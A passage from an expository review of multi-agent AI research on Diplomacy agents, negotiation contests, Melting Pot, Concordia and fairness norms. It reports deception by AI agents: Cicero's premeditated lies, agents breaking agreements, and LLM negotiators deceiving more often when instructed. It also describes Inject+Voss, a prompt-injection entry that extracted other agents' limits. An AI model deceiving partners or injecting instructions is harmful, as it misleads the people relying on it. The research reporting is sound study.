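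With a large λ the player behaves much like a person, and with a very small λ it takes the higher-scoring action whatever people would do. At λ = 0.01 it usually takes the higher-scoring action if people sometimes choose it, but mostly avoids it if people hardly ever do. The penalty favours common human behaviour, kind or not, so if people often betrayed allies in this position, piKL would make betrayal more likely.

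Using a single value of λ means treating every player as equally skilled and predictable. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replaced it with a range of values. In their version, DiL-piKL, each player might be anything from a close imitator of human play to a nearly pure maximiser, and the calculation draws a new λ for each player at every step. During games, the agent assumed that the others' values ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, but chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001. It therefore expected human-like play from the others but was almost free to choose the best reply. On the first turn it used higher values to make its openings look more familiar.

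### Diplodocus against people

The team used DiL-piKL during both self-play and games, and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. Two versions, trained with different values of λ, entered a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a computer but not which one. The tournament also included BRBot, an agent that had learned a best response to the imitation model.

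| Player | Rank among the 43 with at least five games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 |

The ranks come from a rating that also accounts for the opponents' strength and the country each player had. The margins are one standard error, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. DORA's result looks worse as a rank than as a score, since its 13% is about what an average player would get. Still, DORA was superhuman in the two-player game but unremarkable among six people, while the agents that had learned from human play did well.

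Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked one of the two Diplodocus agents as the strongest and also named one of the two as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

### Cicero: adding conversation

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built Cicero, an agent that plays the full game, including conversation in English. Self-play with conversation would have required an enormous amount of computation, and the language could have drifted away from English, as it did in Deal or No Deal. Cicero therefore learned to plan through self-play without messages, using piKL to stay close to human moves, and learned to write messages from human examples. Its 2.7-billion-parameter language model was trained on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 online games.

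Cicero's planner and language model share information through intents. An intent is a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Given an intent to move into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the language model would write a request for that support. To teach the language model how messages relate to moves, the team had to label each human message with an intent. They trained another model to predict moves from conversations in which the players seemed to have been truthful, and used its predictions as the labels. The moves that people actually made would have been unreliable labels, because players lie and change their minds.

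Cicero first predicts what each other player will do, using piKL with an anchor that takes the conversation into account. It then chooses the best response to these predictions. In one of the paper's examples, a message changes the plan. Cicero, playing France, has been fighting England and suggests that they stop.

- If England agrees, Cicero predicts that its fleet will retreat with 85% probability. It pulls back its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
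- If England replies with hostility, Cicero expects an attack with about 90% probability and attacks first.
- If England agrees but asks Cicero to leave two regions undefended, Cicero pulls back the fleet and keeps its armies where they are, because the full request would leave it too exposed.

Cicero in effect estimates how a person who had written a given message would usually move, and whether a different move would benefit that person more. It does not try to detect lies directly.

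The planned moves also become the intents for Cicero's next messages. Cicero's own intent is the move it currently plans to make. The other player's intent is the move that is best for Cicero among those the player is fairly likely to make. Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan at the end of the turn.

Every draft message then passes through several filters. A group of 16 classifiers screens for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removes messages that do not fit the intent. A third estimates how the other players would respond and removes messages likely to lower Cicero's expected score, for instance by revealing an attack.

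Experts rated unfiltered draft messages from 126 situations. They judged 93% of Cicero's drafts consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the board nor the plan. For consistency with the board, the figures were 87% and 62%.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league in the autumn of 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. This probably helped Cicero, because short, hurried messages are easier to imitate and mistakes in them are harder to notice.

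These scores do not show how much Cicero gained from its conversations. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 assessment of Cicero by Wongkamjan and colleagues and conclude that planning skill matters more in Diplomacy than coordination with others. Diplodocus had already reached about the same average score without talking, although against different people.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

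Lying is legal and common in Diplomacy, but Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Their main argument is that Cicero is designed to write messages based on the move it plans to make that turn, even though this can warn an enemy. They concede that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

The paper doesn't report how often this happened in the league, but its tests allow a rough estimate. About 7% of draft messages did not fit the plan, and the filter caught 65% of such messages in a separate test. If both figures held in the league, more than 100 of the 5,277 messages would have contradicted Cicero's plan at the time.

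In *AI deception* (2024), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, Park and colleagues dispute the claim that Cicero was honest. In one game they describe, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea against England. It then promised England to help defend the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed the promise. Park and colleagues call the deception premeditated because Cicero made the plan with Germany before it made the promise to England, so a change of mind cannot explain it. They also describe Cicero attacking players to whom it had promised peace. In another case, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

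The two sides apply different standards. The design ties a message to the plan Cicero has for the current turn when it writes the message. Park and colleagues also ask whether Cicero kept its promises and what its messages led people to believe. The design falls short of that broader standard in several ways.

Cicero's plans change with every new message, so a sincere promise can be false by the end of the turn. Its promises about later turns are even less reliable, because the moves for those turns come from a model that imitates people, not from the planner. Cicero may therefore promise something for next year that it has no plan to do. The filter that removes messages likely to hurt Cicero's position also lets it hide an attack by staying silent about it. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero's play as an example of strategically hiding information.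 Cicero's intents cover only moves, so it could make false statements about other things, such as claiming to have been on the phone.

Cicero gives only a little weight to keeping its promises. When it chooses its final move, it adds λ × ln τ(a) to each move's expected score, where τ(a) is how likely a person would be to make that move after the same conversation and λ is 0.003. Suppose a person would keep the agreement 90% of the time and break it in a particular way 1% of the time. The added term then favours keeping the agreement by 0.003 × ln(0.9/0.01), or about 0.0135. If the scores run from 0 to 1, Cicero breaks the agreement whenever it expects to raise its final score by more than about 1.4 percentage points. Cicero also doesn't model how its messages will affect its relationships later in the game, so it has little reason to protect its reputation.

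None of this requires an intent to deceive. The language model learned from human players, who often lie, and the team selected for truthfulness only when training the model that produced the labels. But the lack of intent doesn't help the person who relied on the promise. "Largely honest" fairly describes how Cicero's messages relate to its immediate plans, but it overstates how reliable Cicero is as a partner.

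Cicero's opponents also didn't know they were talking to a machine. The website disclosed that it took part in AI research, but not that an agent was playing in these games. The team told the players afterwards and asked their permission to publish conversations. It had kept the agent's identity secret partly because several people in earlier experiments without conversation had tried to identify the computer so they could attack it.

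### Agreements, betrayal and sanctions

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies broken promises more directly. The agents exchange formal agreements instead of messages, so a program can check whether each agreement was kept. One set of rules lets two agents agree not to attack each other in the next turn, and the other has them agree on every move that both will make. The agents simulate the results of possible agreements and look for one close to the Nash bargaining solution, using the expected result of no agreement as the disagreement point.

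When agreements were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not. The researchers then let some agents, called "deviators", break agreements. Deviators made agreements in the same way as other agents, assumed that the other side would comply, and chose the move that was then best for themselves. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

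Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused all further agreements with a player that had broken one, much as grim trigger stops cooperating after a defection. Others, called sanctioning agents, went further and tried to harm the offender for the rest of the game. They chose moves to maximise

own chance of winning − α × offender's chance of winning,

with α set to 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance of winning and the offender 25%, while another gives them 18% and 15%. An ordinary agent prefers the first move. A sanctioning agent prefers the second, because 18 − 15 is more than 20 − 25. It gives up two points of its own chance to take ten from the offender.

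Refusing further agreements with deviators removed much of their advantage. Sanctions worked better, and where sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won more often than deviators. Agents using either defence cooperated normally with those that kept their agreements, so the defence put them at no disadvantage until another agent broke one.

A harder test used a deviator that kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. Kramár and colleagues tuned both thresholds to maximise its wins against six sanctioning agents. The tuned deviator kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its agreements, depending on the rules, and won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents.

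But the average can mislead, because an agent can be honest almost always and still betray its partners when it matters most. In games where this deviator broke its word under the non-aggression rules, it did so on about turn 82 of 101, and it won 53% of those games. This is another reason not to judge Cicero by the share of its messages that were true.

Imposing sanctions also lowers an agent's own payoff, so each agent does better if others impose them. The researchers found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, so further learning could gradually reduce sanctioning. They suggest that repeated games with the same opponents, or a shared record of past behaviour, might make it more stable. In their experiments every game started afresh, so a betrayal near the end had few consequences.

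### Language models as players

More recent agents use general-purpose language models. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned one to play no-press Diplomacy. The model reads a description of the board and chooses an order for one unit at a time, given the orders it has already chosen, so it doesn't have to choose among a huge number of combinations. The training data came from games played by DipNet. A piKL search with DipNet as the human-like anchor estimated the value of the moves, and the language model learned to favour the same moves as piKL.

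Choosing one order at a time was essential. Against six DipNet agents, the full system scored 29.4%, while a fine-tuned model that chose all its orders at once scored 0.8%. When both played without search in a mixed group of agents, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. DipLLM also scored above the 14.3% average against six Ciceros that used search.

Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, but they estimated Cicero's total from the number of processors it used. DipLLM did not exchange messages with other players or play against people, so it has outperformed Cicero only at choosing moves. Its results show that the piKL compromise between winning and human-like play also works as a training target for a language model.

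*Cooperate to Compete* tests negotiation in a simpler game modelled on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions. A player sees only the territories it holds or borders. Once per turn it can start a private conversation of up to eight messages, but agreements are not binding. It can also send troops to strengthen another player.

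O'Neill and colleagues recruited 40 people to play 82 games, each against three language models, and had models play from the same starting positions for comparison. People won 41.5% of their games, a mixture of six models won 22.0%, and the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6%. The models were not trained for this game, so their behaviour came from their general training and the instructions.

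The models were more accommodating than people. On average, they promised to send troops in 38% of their deals, compared with 6% for people. Gemini accepted 80% of its deals without a counteroffer, while people accepted 56%. Gemini also kept 78% of its agreements, compared with 65% for people. The mixture of models kept 70%, which is too close to the human rate to rule out chance.

But the mixture of models also deceived the other player in 20% of negotiations, and Gemini did so in 31%, judging by the private reasoning the models wrote before each message. The researchers could not read people's thoughts, so there is no comparable figure for humans.

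When O'Neill and colleagues gave an agent a short instruction to deceive whenever necessary, the share of its negotiations that involved deception rose from 21% to 83%, and the share of agreements it kept fell from 71% to 62%. Its win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. An instruction to bargain harder raised the win rate almost as much, to 30.9%, so an owner can make the agent win more often without telling it to lie.

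The opponents had no such instructions, so the experiment does not show what would happen if everyone lied. In another test, the researchers told an agent to deal with a single partner, and it kept 77% of its agreements instead of 71%. Having only one partner may therefore make an agent more likely to keep its word. Its win rate was lower, at 16.7%, though that difference could be due to chance.

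## Melting Pot and Concordia: testing agents with unfamiliar partners

An agent's score depends partly on its co-players, and researchers often test trained agents only with the partners they trained with. A high score with those partners can come from a convention that only those agents share, as it did for the separate DORA runs in Diplomacy. It can also come from never having played against a partner that cheats, as with the language models trained on summed rewards in Trust-and-Split.

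Melting Pot, a set of test games from DeepMind, measures how well trained agents deal with unfamiliar partners. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) illustrate the aim with a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so they have to drive well among human drivers and rival makes, and traffic must still flow if the company made nearly every car on the road.

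### From training to test

A Melting Pot test combines a game with a set of agents called the background population. The developer trains its own agents, the focal population, with unlimited access to the game but no access to the background agents. The evaluator then mixes the two populations. During the test, the focal agents can respond to what they observe, but their networks no longer change. Melting Pot uses its background agents only for testing, whereas Google's mixed pool used varied partners during training to change what agents learn.

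A test with focal agents in the majority shows whether their way of playing still works when a few unfamiliar agents join, while a test with them in the minority shows whether they can recognise and follow the existing group's conventions. Another test fills every place with copies of one focal agent to show what happens when everyone behaves that way.

The evaluator draws each focal player independently, which penalises a fixed division of labour. Suppose two agents trained together in a cleaning game, and one learned only to clean and the other only to harvest. Two independent draws produce two cleaners or two harvesters half the time. An agent therefore has to work out during the game which job needs doing.

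Most of the background agents are also trained with reinforcement learning. A designer decides how an agent should behave, rewards it for the relevant events, and sometimes joins several learned behaviours with a few lines of code. One agent for Clean Up, Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, cleans the river only if others are cleaning. The team built about 85 tests this way, from 21 games with two to sixteen players each.

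### A worked example

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms. Each algorithm had a selfish version, in which agents kept their own rewards, and a prosocial version, in which they shared them. The table shows average returns for one algorithm, V-MPO, in Commons Harvest: Open, where apples stop growing back in a patch if the players pick them all.

| Co-players | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
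|---|---|---|
| Training partners only | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| First background population | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Second background population | 15.9 | 13.4 |

Among themselves, the prosocial agents earned four times as much as the selfish ones. Their lead shrank in the first test and disappeared in the second. The selfish agents earned about the same in every setting, presumably because they already over-harvested, so unfamiliar partners could do little further damage.

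Returns in different games are not comparable, so Melting Pot converts them to a common scale:

score = (agent's return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return).

Scores are scaled so that the worst agent in each test gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the second test, the worst agent moved at random and earned 2.3, while the best earned 16.7. The selfish agents earned 15.9, so their score is (15.9 − 2.3)/(16.7 − 2.3) = 0.94. The prosocial agents' score is 0.77.

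A score of 0.94 means only that no other agent did much better. To estimate the best achievable score, the team trained "exploiters" directly on each test. The exploiters did poorly in this game and in Clean Up because they were selfish and the games require cooperation. The best achievable score could be much higher than 16.7, although the 65.7 from training may not be achievable with the background agents present.

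### Selfish and prosocial training compared

Over the whole suite, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones. In some games, this was because shared rewards are hard to learn from, and agents left the work to others. In other games, such as Bach or Stravinsky, the problem appeared only at test time. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to choose the same concert but prefer different ones. Two of the three prosocial versions did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but scored closer to random play when paired with strangers. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to training in which everyone cooperated, which left the agents easy for defectors to exploit.

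The exception was Clean Up, where only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. This fits the earlier finding that selfish learners do not clean the river. Neither kind of reward works in every game, so the team concludes that agents need to adjust their generosity to the situation.

In some of the suite's games, no agent learned enough for the test to be informative. In the two cooking games, no agent beat random play, even with its training partners.

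### The Melting Pot contest

The organisers of a public contest in 2023 scored entries on a scale taken from the suite's second version. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that a score above 1 meant an entry beat the best of the suite's baseline agents, and a score below 0 meant it did worse than the worst of them. The paper also estimates how much these scores depended on cooperative abilities. Leading entries tended to do well in tests that did not call for cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries seemed to cooperate better. The winner reportedly relied on hard-coded rules tailored to particular games.

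The test's design makes such a strategy possible. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) assumes that agents already know the game, so a poor result reflects trouble with unfamiliar individuals rather than unfamiliar rules. But a developer who knows the game can write a good routine for it by hand. If the routine earns points whatever the strangers do, the entry scores well without learning anything about them.

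### Concordia: social dilemmas told in text

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that applied the same approach to language models in autumn 2024. Concordia is a program that simulates social life. A "game master" describes a situation, each agent writes what it tries to do, and the game master decides what happens.

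In one of the five settings, workers decide each day whether to strike. A large enough strike wins higher wages for everyone, but each striker gives up the day's pay. In another, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep the support of their own villagers. The other three involve merchants haggling over fruit, friends choosing a pub, and reality show contestants playing the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt.

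Every entry ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters. The 25 teams submitted only the code around it, which managed the agent's memory, did calculations and decided what to ask the model before each action. The contest therefore compared ways of prompting one model and did not test any training methods that might make a model cooperate.

Teams could practise on published versions of the five settings. The organisers then tested the entries on 14 new versions, with different times, places and co-players. Most co-players offered a chance to cooperate, but the organisers included some that did not, to see whether agents would adapt.

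Each agent's score was its own return, rescaled so that 0 was the lowest value possible in that test and 1 the highest. Smith and colleagues treat this as a measure of cooperation because they designed the settings so that an agent generally had to cooperate to do well. The average score was 0.426. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent, and most did about as well as it or significantly worse.

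### Where the Concordia agents failed

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each test with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower on tests labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion most distinguished the best agents from the baseline, while the lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Agents also lost track of their goals or acted selfishly when their own code instructed otherwise.

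In one haggling transcript, a merchant selling bruised apples tells the buyer that she paid two coins for each, offers them at one and a half, and then comes down to one and a quarter, so by her own account she is selling at a loss. The team used a language model to summarise behaviour, and its summary credited her with balancing "assertiveness with flexibility". Unless she was bluffing about what she paid, the summary presents a mistake as cooperative bargaining.

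Some of these failures are probably due more to Gemma 2 than to language models in general. The model sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, and much more capable models have appeared since. *CoopEval*, which ran six models under identical rules, found large differences between them. Several contestants also reported that their agents scored much higher on the practice versions, so they may have tuned their code to those versions.

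### The leader that came last

The tests differed too much to compare raw scores directly, so the organisers ranked entries by Elo rating, a system from chess in which an agent gains points by beating others. They then had the five highest-rated entries and the baseline agent play one another. The table shortens the agents' names, and only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Agent | Rating among all 26 agents | Rating in the final |
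|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1,588 | 1,433 |
| Fluffy Agent | 1,577 | 1,538 |
| Super Agent | 1,566 | 1,476 |
| CGCal | 1,564 | 1,561 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 1,562 | 1,533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1,477 | 1,459 |

Megamind fell from first place to last, and CGCal rose from fourth to first. Under the usual Elo formula, Megamind would beat the baseline about 65% of the time based on the ratings in the first column, and about 46% based on those in the second.

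The first five agents were only 26 Elo points apart, and Elo ratings are noisy when agents are that close. Smith and colleagues therefore also ranked the finalists with three voting methods, which treat each result as a ballot. All three put CGCal first, Megamind fourth and the baseline last. Megamind therefore lost the lead under every method but fell below the baseline only under Elo.

### 180,000 negotiations between prompted agents

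In February 2025, MIT researchers held a much larger competition that dealt only with bargaining. Vaccaro, Curhan and colleagues describe it in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The 278 participants wrote instructions for a language model, again without training it, and the resulting agents held 180,098 negotiations.

In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each of three negotiations. One was over the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The other two, over a rental contract and a job offer, covered several issues, so both sides could gain if each gave way on the issues that mattered less to it.

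The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own interests. They then estimated how each outcome varied with the two ratings:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error.

Across all negotiations, including failed ones, warmer agents earned more points for themselves, created more joint value and left a better impression on the other side. In the chair negotiation, warmer agents claimed more value, and so did more dominant ones.

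Among completed deals alone, however, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and warmth no longer had a clear effect on the value the two sides created together. Dominant agents earned more in these deals. Warm agents did better overall because they reached deals more often, while dominant agents lost part of their advantage when negotiations broke down.

The differences per deal were small, according to a regression table in one version of the paper. In the contract negotiations, 50 extra points of warmth went with earning about 30 fewer points per deal, and 50 extra points of dominance with earning about 21 more, compared with a baseline of about 1,804. The two traits together explained only about 0.5% of the variation. A modest difference in the number of deals can outweigh such a small difference in terms. For example, if a cold agent earns 1,800 points per deal and closes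 70% of its negotiations, while a warm one earns 1,770 and closes 80%, the cold agent averages 1,260 points per negotiation and the warm one 1,416, assuming a failed negotiation earns nothing. Lewis and colleagues' most aggressive model also had trouble closing deals with people in Deal or No Deal.

### Warm is not the same as cooperative

Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result with Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma around 1980, in which "nice" strategies did best. But Axelrod called a strategy nice if it was never the first to defect. Warmth is a manner of speaking, so a warm agent can still press for every possible advantage.

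An entry called Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions told it to build rapport, find out what the other side needed and use that knowledge to get as much as it could. They also told it to open with an extreme offer and never reveal its own limits. GlobeNewswire (2026) reports that the agent did well in the competition, both at reaching deals and at claiming value. A ruthless agent called The Art of the Deal did badly because other agents kept walking away.

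The link between warmth and success may not be causal either. The regressions compare instructions written by different people, and careful writers may have asked for warmth along with other things that helped. The cold end of the scale also included an entry that only told the agent to be "the worst negotiator possible". A better test would add or remove warmth and keep the rest of the instructions the same.

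Warmth may also matter less when one side has few alternatives. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, points out in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a weak party may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves.

Another successful entry, Inject+Voss, sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction, a trick that would hardly work on a person. The message asked the agent to list its opening, middle and final offers and promised that the answer would stay hidden. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value, so many agents presumably complied. According to an earlier version of the paper, Inject+Voss was also in the bottom 4% for the impression it left. The prize for best overall performance went to an agent that reasoned through its goals and limits before each negotiation and guarded against attempts to extract them.

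### How the choice of partners picks the winner

The prisoner's dilemma shows why a pool of partners can favour one kind of agent. Suppose that a newcomer plays long games in a pool where a share c of the players always cooperate and the rest play tit-for-tat. A newcomer that plays tit-for-tat averages 3 points per round with everyone. A constant defector averages 5 against the unconditional cooperators and about 1 against the others, or

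5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c.

The defector beats tit-for-tat if c is more than one half. With 40% unconditional cooperators it averages 2.6 and loses, and with 60% it averages 3.4 and wins. The two agents are the same in both cases, so their ranking depends entirely on which partners the organisers chose.

The same example shows how a score can reward exploitation. The defector's extra points come from players who earn nothing against it, but Melting Pot's main score leaves out the background agents' returns. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting those returns separately. When they did this for tests where focal agents were not the majority, the background agents earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The suite's overall ranking would therefore be quite different if it also counted the returns of the people or agents that the focal agents play with.

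Background agents also cannot look for a particular entry's weaknesses, because their designers fixed their behaviour before the entry existed. Melting Pot's exploiters do learn, but only to beat the background agents. Piche and colleagues ran a more demanding test by training new agents to exploit a finished one. To test contest entries this way, organisers would have to train a new opponent for each one.

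## Cooperative agents that disagree about a fair split

Two agents that are unfamiliar with each other can fail to reach a deal even if neither tries to exploit the other, because they may have learned different ideas of what is fair. This problem arises in bargaining games because they usually have several good outcomes, and the players prefer different ones. It doesn't come up in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome.

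Suppose two players divide a resource that is worth more to one of them. If the first player takes a share s, it gets 10s points and the second gets 4(1 − s). Without a deal, both get 0. Every division that uses up the resource is Pareto-optimal, so the players need another standard to choose one.

| Standard | First player's share | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | 10, 0 | 10 |
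| Nash bargaining solution | 50% | 5, 2 | 7 |
| Equal payoffs | 29% | 2.86, 2.86 | 5.71 |

Suppose the first player gets a share s, and the two players' payoffs are 10s and 4(1 − s). The total payoff, 4 + 6s, is highest when the first player gets everything (s = 1). The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the payoffs, 10s × 4(1 − s), which peaks at s = 1/2. The payoffs are equal at s = 2/7.

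If the first player insists on the Nash split, it demands half the resource. If the second insists on equal payoffs, it demands five sevenths, or 71%. These demands add up to 121%, so the players reach no deal and get nothing, although each asked only for what it considers fair. If they swapped standards, the first player would ask for 29% and the second for 50%. They would get 2.86 and 2 points, and 21% of the resource would go unclaimed. The players therefore lose the most from disagreeing when each holds the standard that favours it.

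### What the standards take into account

Adding or comparing two players' points makes sense only if a point means the same to both. Suppose a designer records the second player's payoff in units one third the size, so that it becomes 12(1 − s). This changes nothing for either player, but maximizing the total payoff now gives the whole resource to the second player instead of the first, and equalizing payoffs gives the first player 55% instead of 29%. The Nash solution still gives each player half.

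The Nash solution is useful when rewards have no common unit, as when one company wants a lower price and the other wants more time to deliver. If the rewards measure the same thing, such as days free of pain, it is harder to justify giving one player 5 and the other 2.

The Nash solution can also leave a player worse off after an option improves. Suppose two players can choose a deal worth 7 to each or a deal worth 6 to each. They choose the deal worth 7. If the other deal improves to 10 for the first player and 6 for the second, the Nash solution switches to it because the product of its payoffs is 60, compared with 49. The second player then gets 6 instead of 7, even though no deal has become worse for that player. A rule requiring equal payoffs would keep both players at 7.

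In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) compare these standards and a fourth, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most they could get. In the example, it gives the same outcome as the Nash solution, because each player gets half of their maximum (5 of 10 and 2 of 4). All four standards are impartial, meaning that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which player gets which payoff. None of them has all the other properties the paper lists as desirable.

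Impartiality rules out some claims about what is fair. If the possible outcomes are (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player prefers (1, 11), but no impartial standard supports it. An impartial standard ranks (1, 11) equally with (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10).

### Training agents on different standards

Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for a clash between agents whose owners trained them separately to maximise different measures of joint welfare. Their simplest test is a repeated, uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky. The players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, which gives the larger total, or 2 each if both choose Stravinsky. They get nothing if they choose differently. If they picked between the two by tossing a coin that both can see, they would average 3 and 1.5, which maximises the Nash product.

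In the other test, a modified Coin Game, two players can collect a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together. Doing so produces the largest total payoff but benefits one player more. Each player can also collect "disagreement" coins of its own colour without the other's help. Under a standard that penalises inequality, the player who gains less can therefore take some of these coins without being punished.

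The researchers trained some agents with LOLA, which has no explicit standard of fairness, and others with approximate Markov tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen standard and a punishment policy that minimises the co-player's reward. It compares the co-player's moves with what the cooperative policy would have done, and punishes the co-player if the difference looks like defection. One standard was total reward, and the other was total reward minus a penalty for the gap between the players' smoothed rewards, much like the inequality penalties that Hughes and colleagues used in Cleanup and Harvest.

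In the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from separate training runs usually still cooperated. In the two uneven games, agents did slightly worse with partners from other runs if both had been trained on the same fairness standard, and much worse if they had been trained on different ones. LOLA agents also did worse with partners from other runs in the uneven Bach or Stravinsky, because separate runs settled on different outcomes.

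The table shows the results for approximate Markov tit-for-tat in the modified Coin Game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards.

| First player accepts | Second accepts total only | Second accepts inequality penalty only | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality penalty only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
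| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two standards scored 0.12 in one seating and 0.92 in the other, so the average of 0.52 would describe neither case. The worked example suggests that the scores differ because each agent holds the standard that favours itself in the low-scoring seating and the standard that favours its partner in the high-scoring one. This explanation assumes that the first player gains more from the cooperation coins.

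The experiments exaggerate some differences and may miss others. Stastny and colleagues discarded runs in which agents trained to maximize the total payoff learned the equal outcome instead. In the modified Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents settled close to an equal outcome, so the researchers labelled those slightly nearer the largest total as a separate group. Agents paired across the two groups lost only slightly more than agents paired within a group. The strong evidence therefore comes from agents whose designers deliberately gave them different standards of fairness.

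### Accepting more than one norm

Ordinary approximate Markov tit-for-tat handles normative disagreement badly. It cannot respond to a mismatch in the uneven Bach or Stravinsky, because the mismatch gains the co-player nothing and so does not count as defection. In the modified Coin Game, it wrongly punishes some moves that served a different impartial standard.

Stastny and colleagues therefore gave the agent a list of acceptable standards. This makes it norm-adaptive, meaning it can follow different norms depending on what its co-player does. The agent starts with one standard drawn from the list. If the co-player's moves fit another standard on the list, the agent draws again. It punishes the co-player only if the moves look like defection rather than a different idea of fairness.

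One agent that accepts both standards of fairness prevents most of the damage. In the bad seating, the score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 if that agent is the second player, and to 0.91 if it is the first. Cooperation breaks down only if the two agents accept no standard in common.

Longer lists delay agreement, though. If both agents draw from the same list, with each standard equally likely, they take two draws on average to match when the list has two standards and ten draws when it has ten. An agent can shorten the search by favouring the standards its co-player is likely to hold.

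The agents also knew each other's rewards, and the researchers wrote the list and the switching procedure by hand. A real negotiator would have to find out what a deal is worth to the other side, which may lie about it, as in Deal or No Deal. If the second player in the worked example claimed to get only 2(1 − s), equal payoffs would give it five sixths of the resource. That share is really worth 3.33 points to it, compared with the 2.86 it would get by telling the truth.

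### Why flexibility invites pressure

A flexible agent that meets an inflexible one follows the inflexible agent's standard. This gives owners a reason to send inflexible agents. Suppose the first owner in the worked example prefers the Nash split, the second prefers equal payoffs, and two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either.

| | Second is flexible | Second insists on equal payoffs |
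|---|---|---|
| First is flexible | 3.93, 2.43 | 2.86, 2.86 |
| First insists on Nash split | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

When cooperative agents disagree about a fair split, they face a game of chicken, where an agent gains by insisting only if the other gives way. A norm-adaptive agent prevents a breakdown, but the side that refuses to adapt can get most of the gain from that flexibility.

Stastny and colleagues argue that better training can't remove this trade-off. If each standard corresponds to an equilibrium, an agent facing a committed co-player can earn no more than it would by adopting the co-player's standard. In the example, this limit is 2.86 points for the first player and 2 for the second, so even a mismatch that avoids breakdown wastes 21% of the resource. An agent can do better across many partners only by adapting to them, which gives its co-players a reason to insist on their own standards.

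Strong punishment makes a mismatch between norms worse. Suppose both players in the uneven Bach or Stravinsky game use grim trigger, so each punishes any departure from its own norm forever. The first player can hold the second to at most 1 point per round by always choosing Bach, and the second can hold the first to at most 2 by always choosing Stravinsky. If both punish at once, their choices never match and each gets 0 in every round. Grim trigger protects against defectors, but here each player is using it to punish a co-player that was trying to cooperate.

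### Settling the norm beforehand

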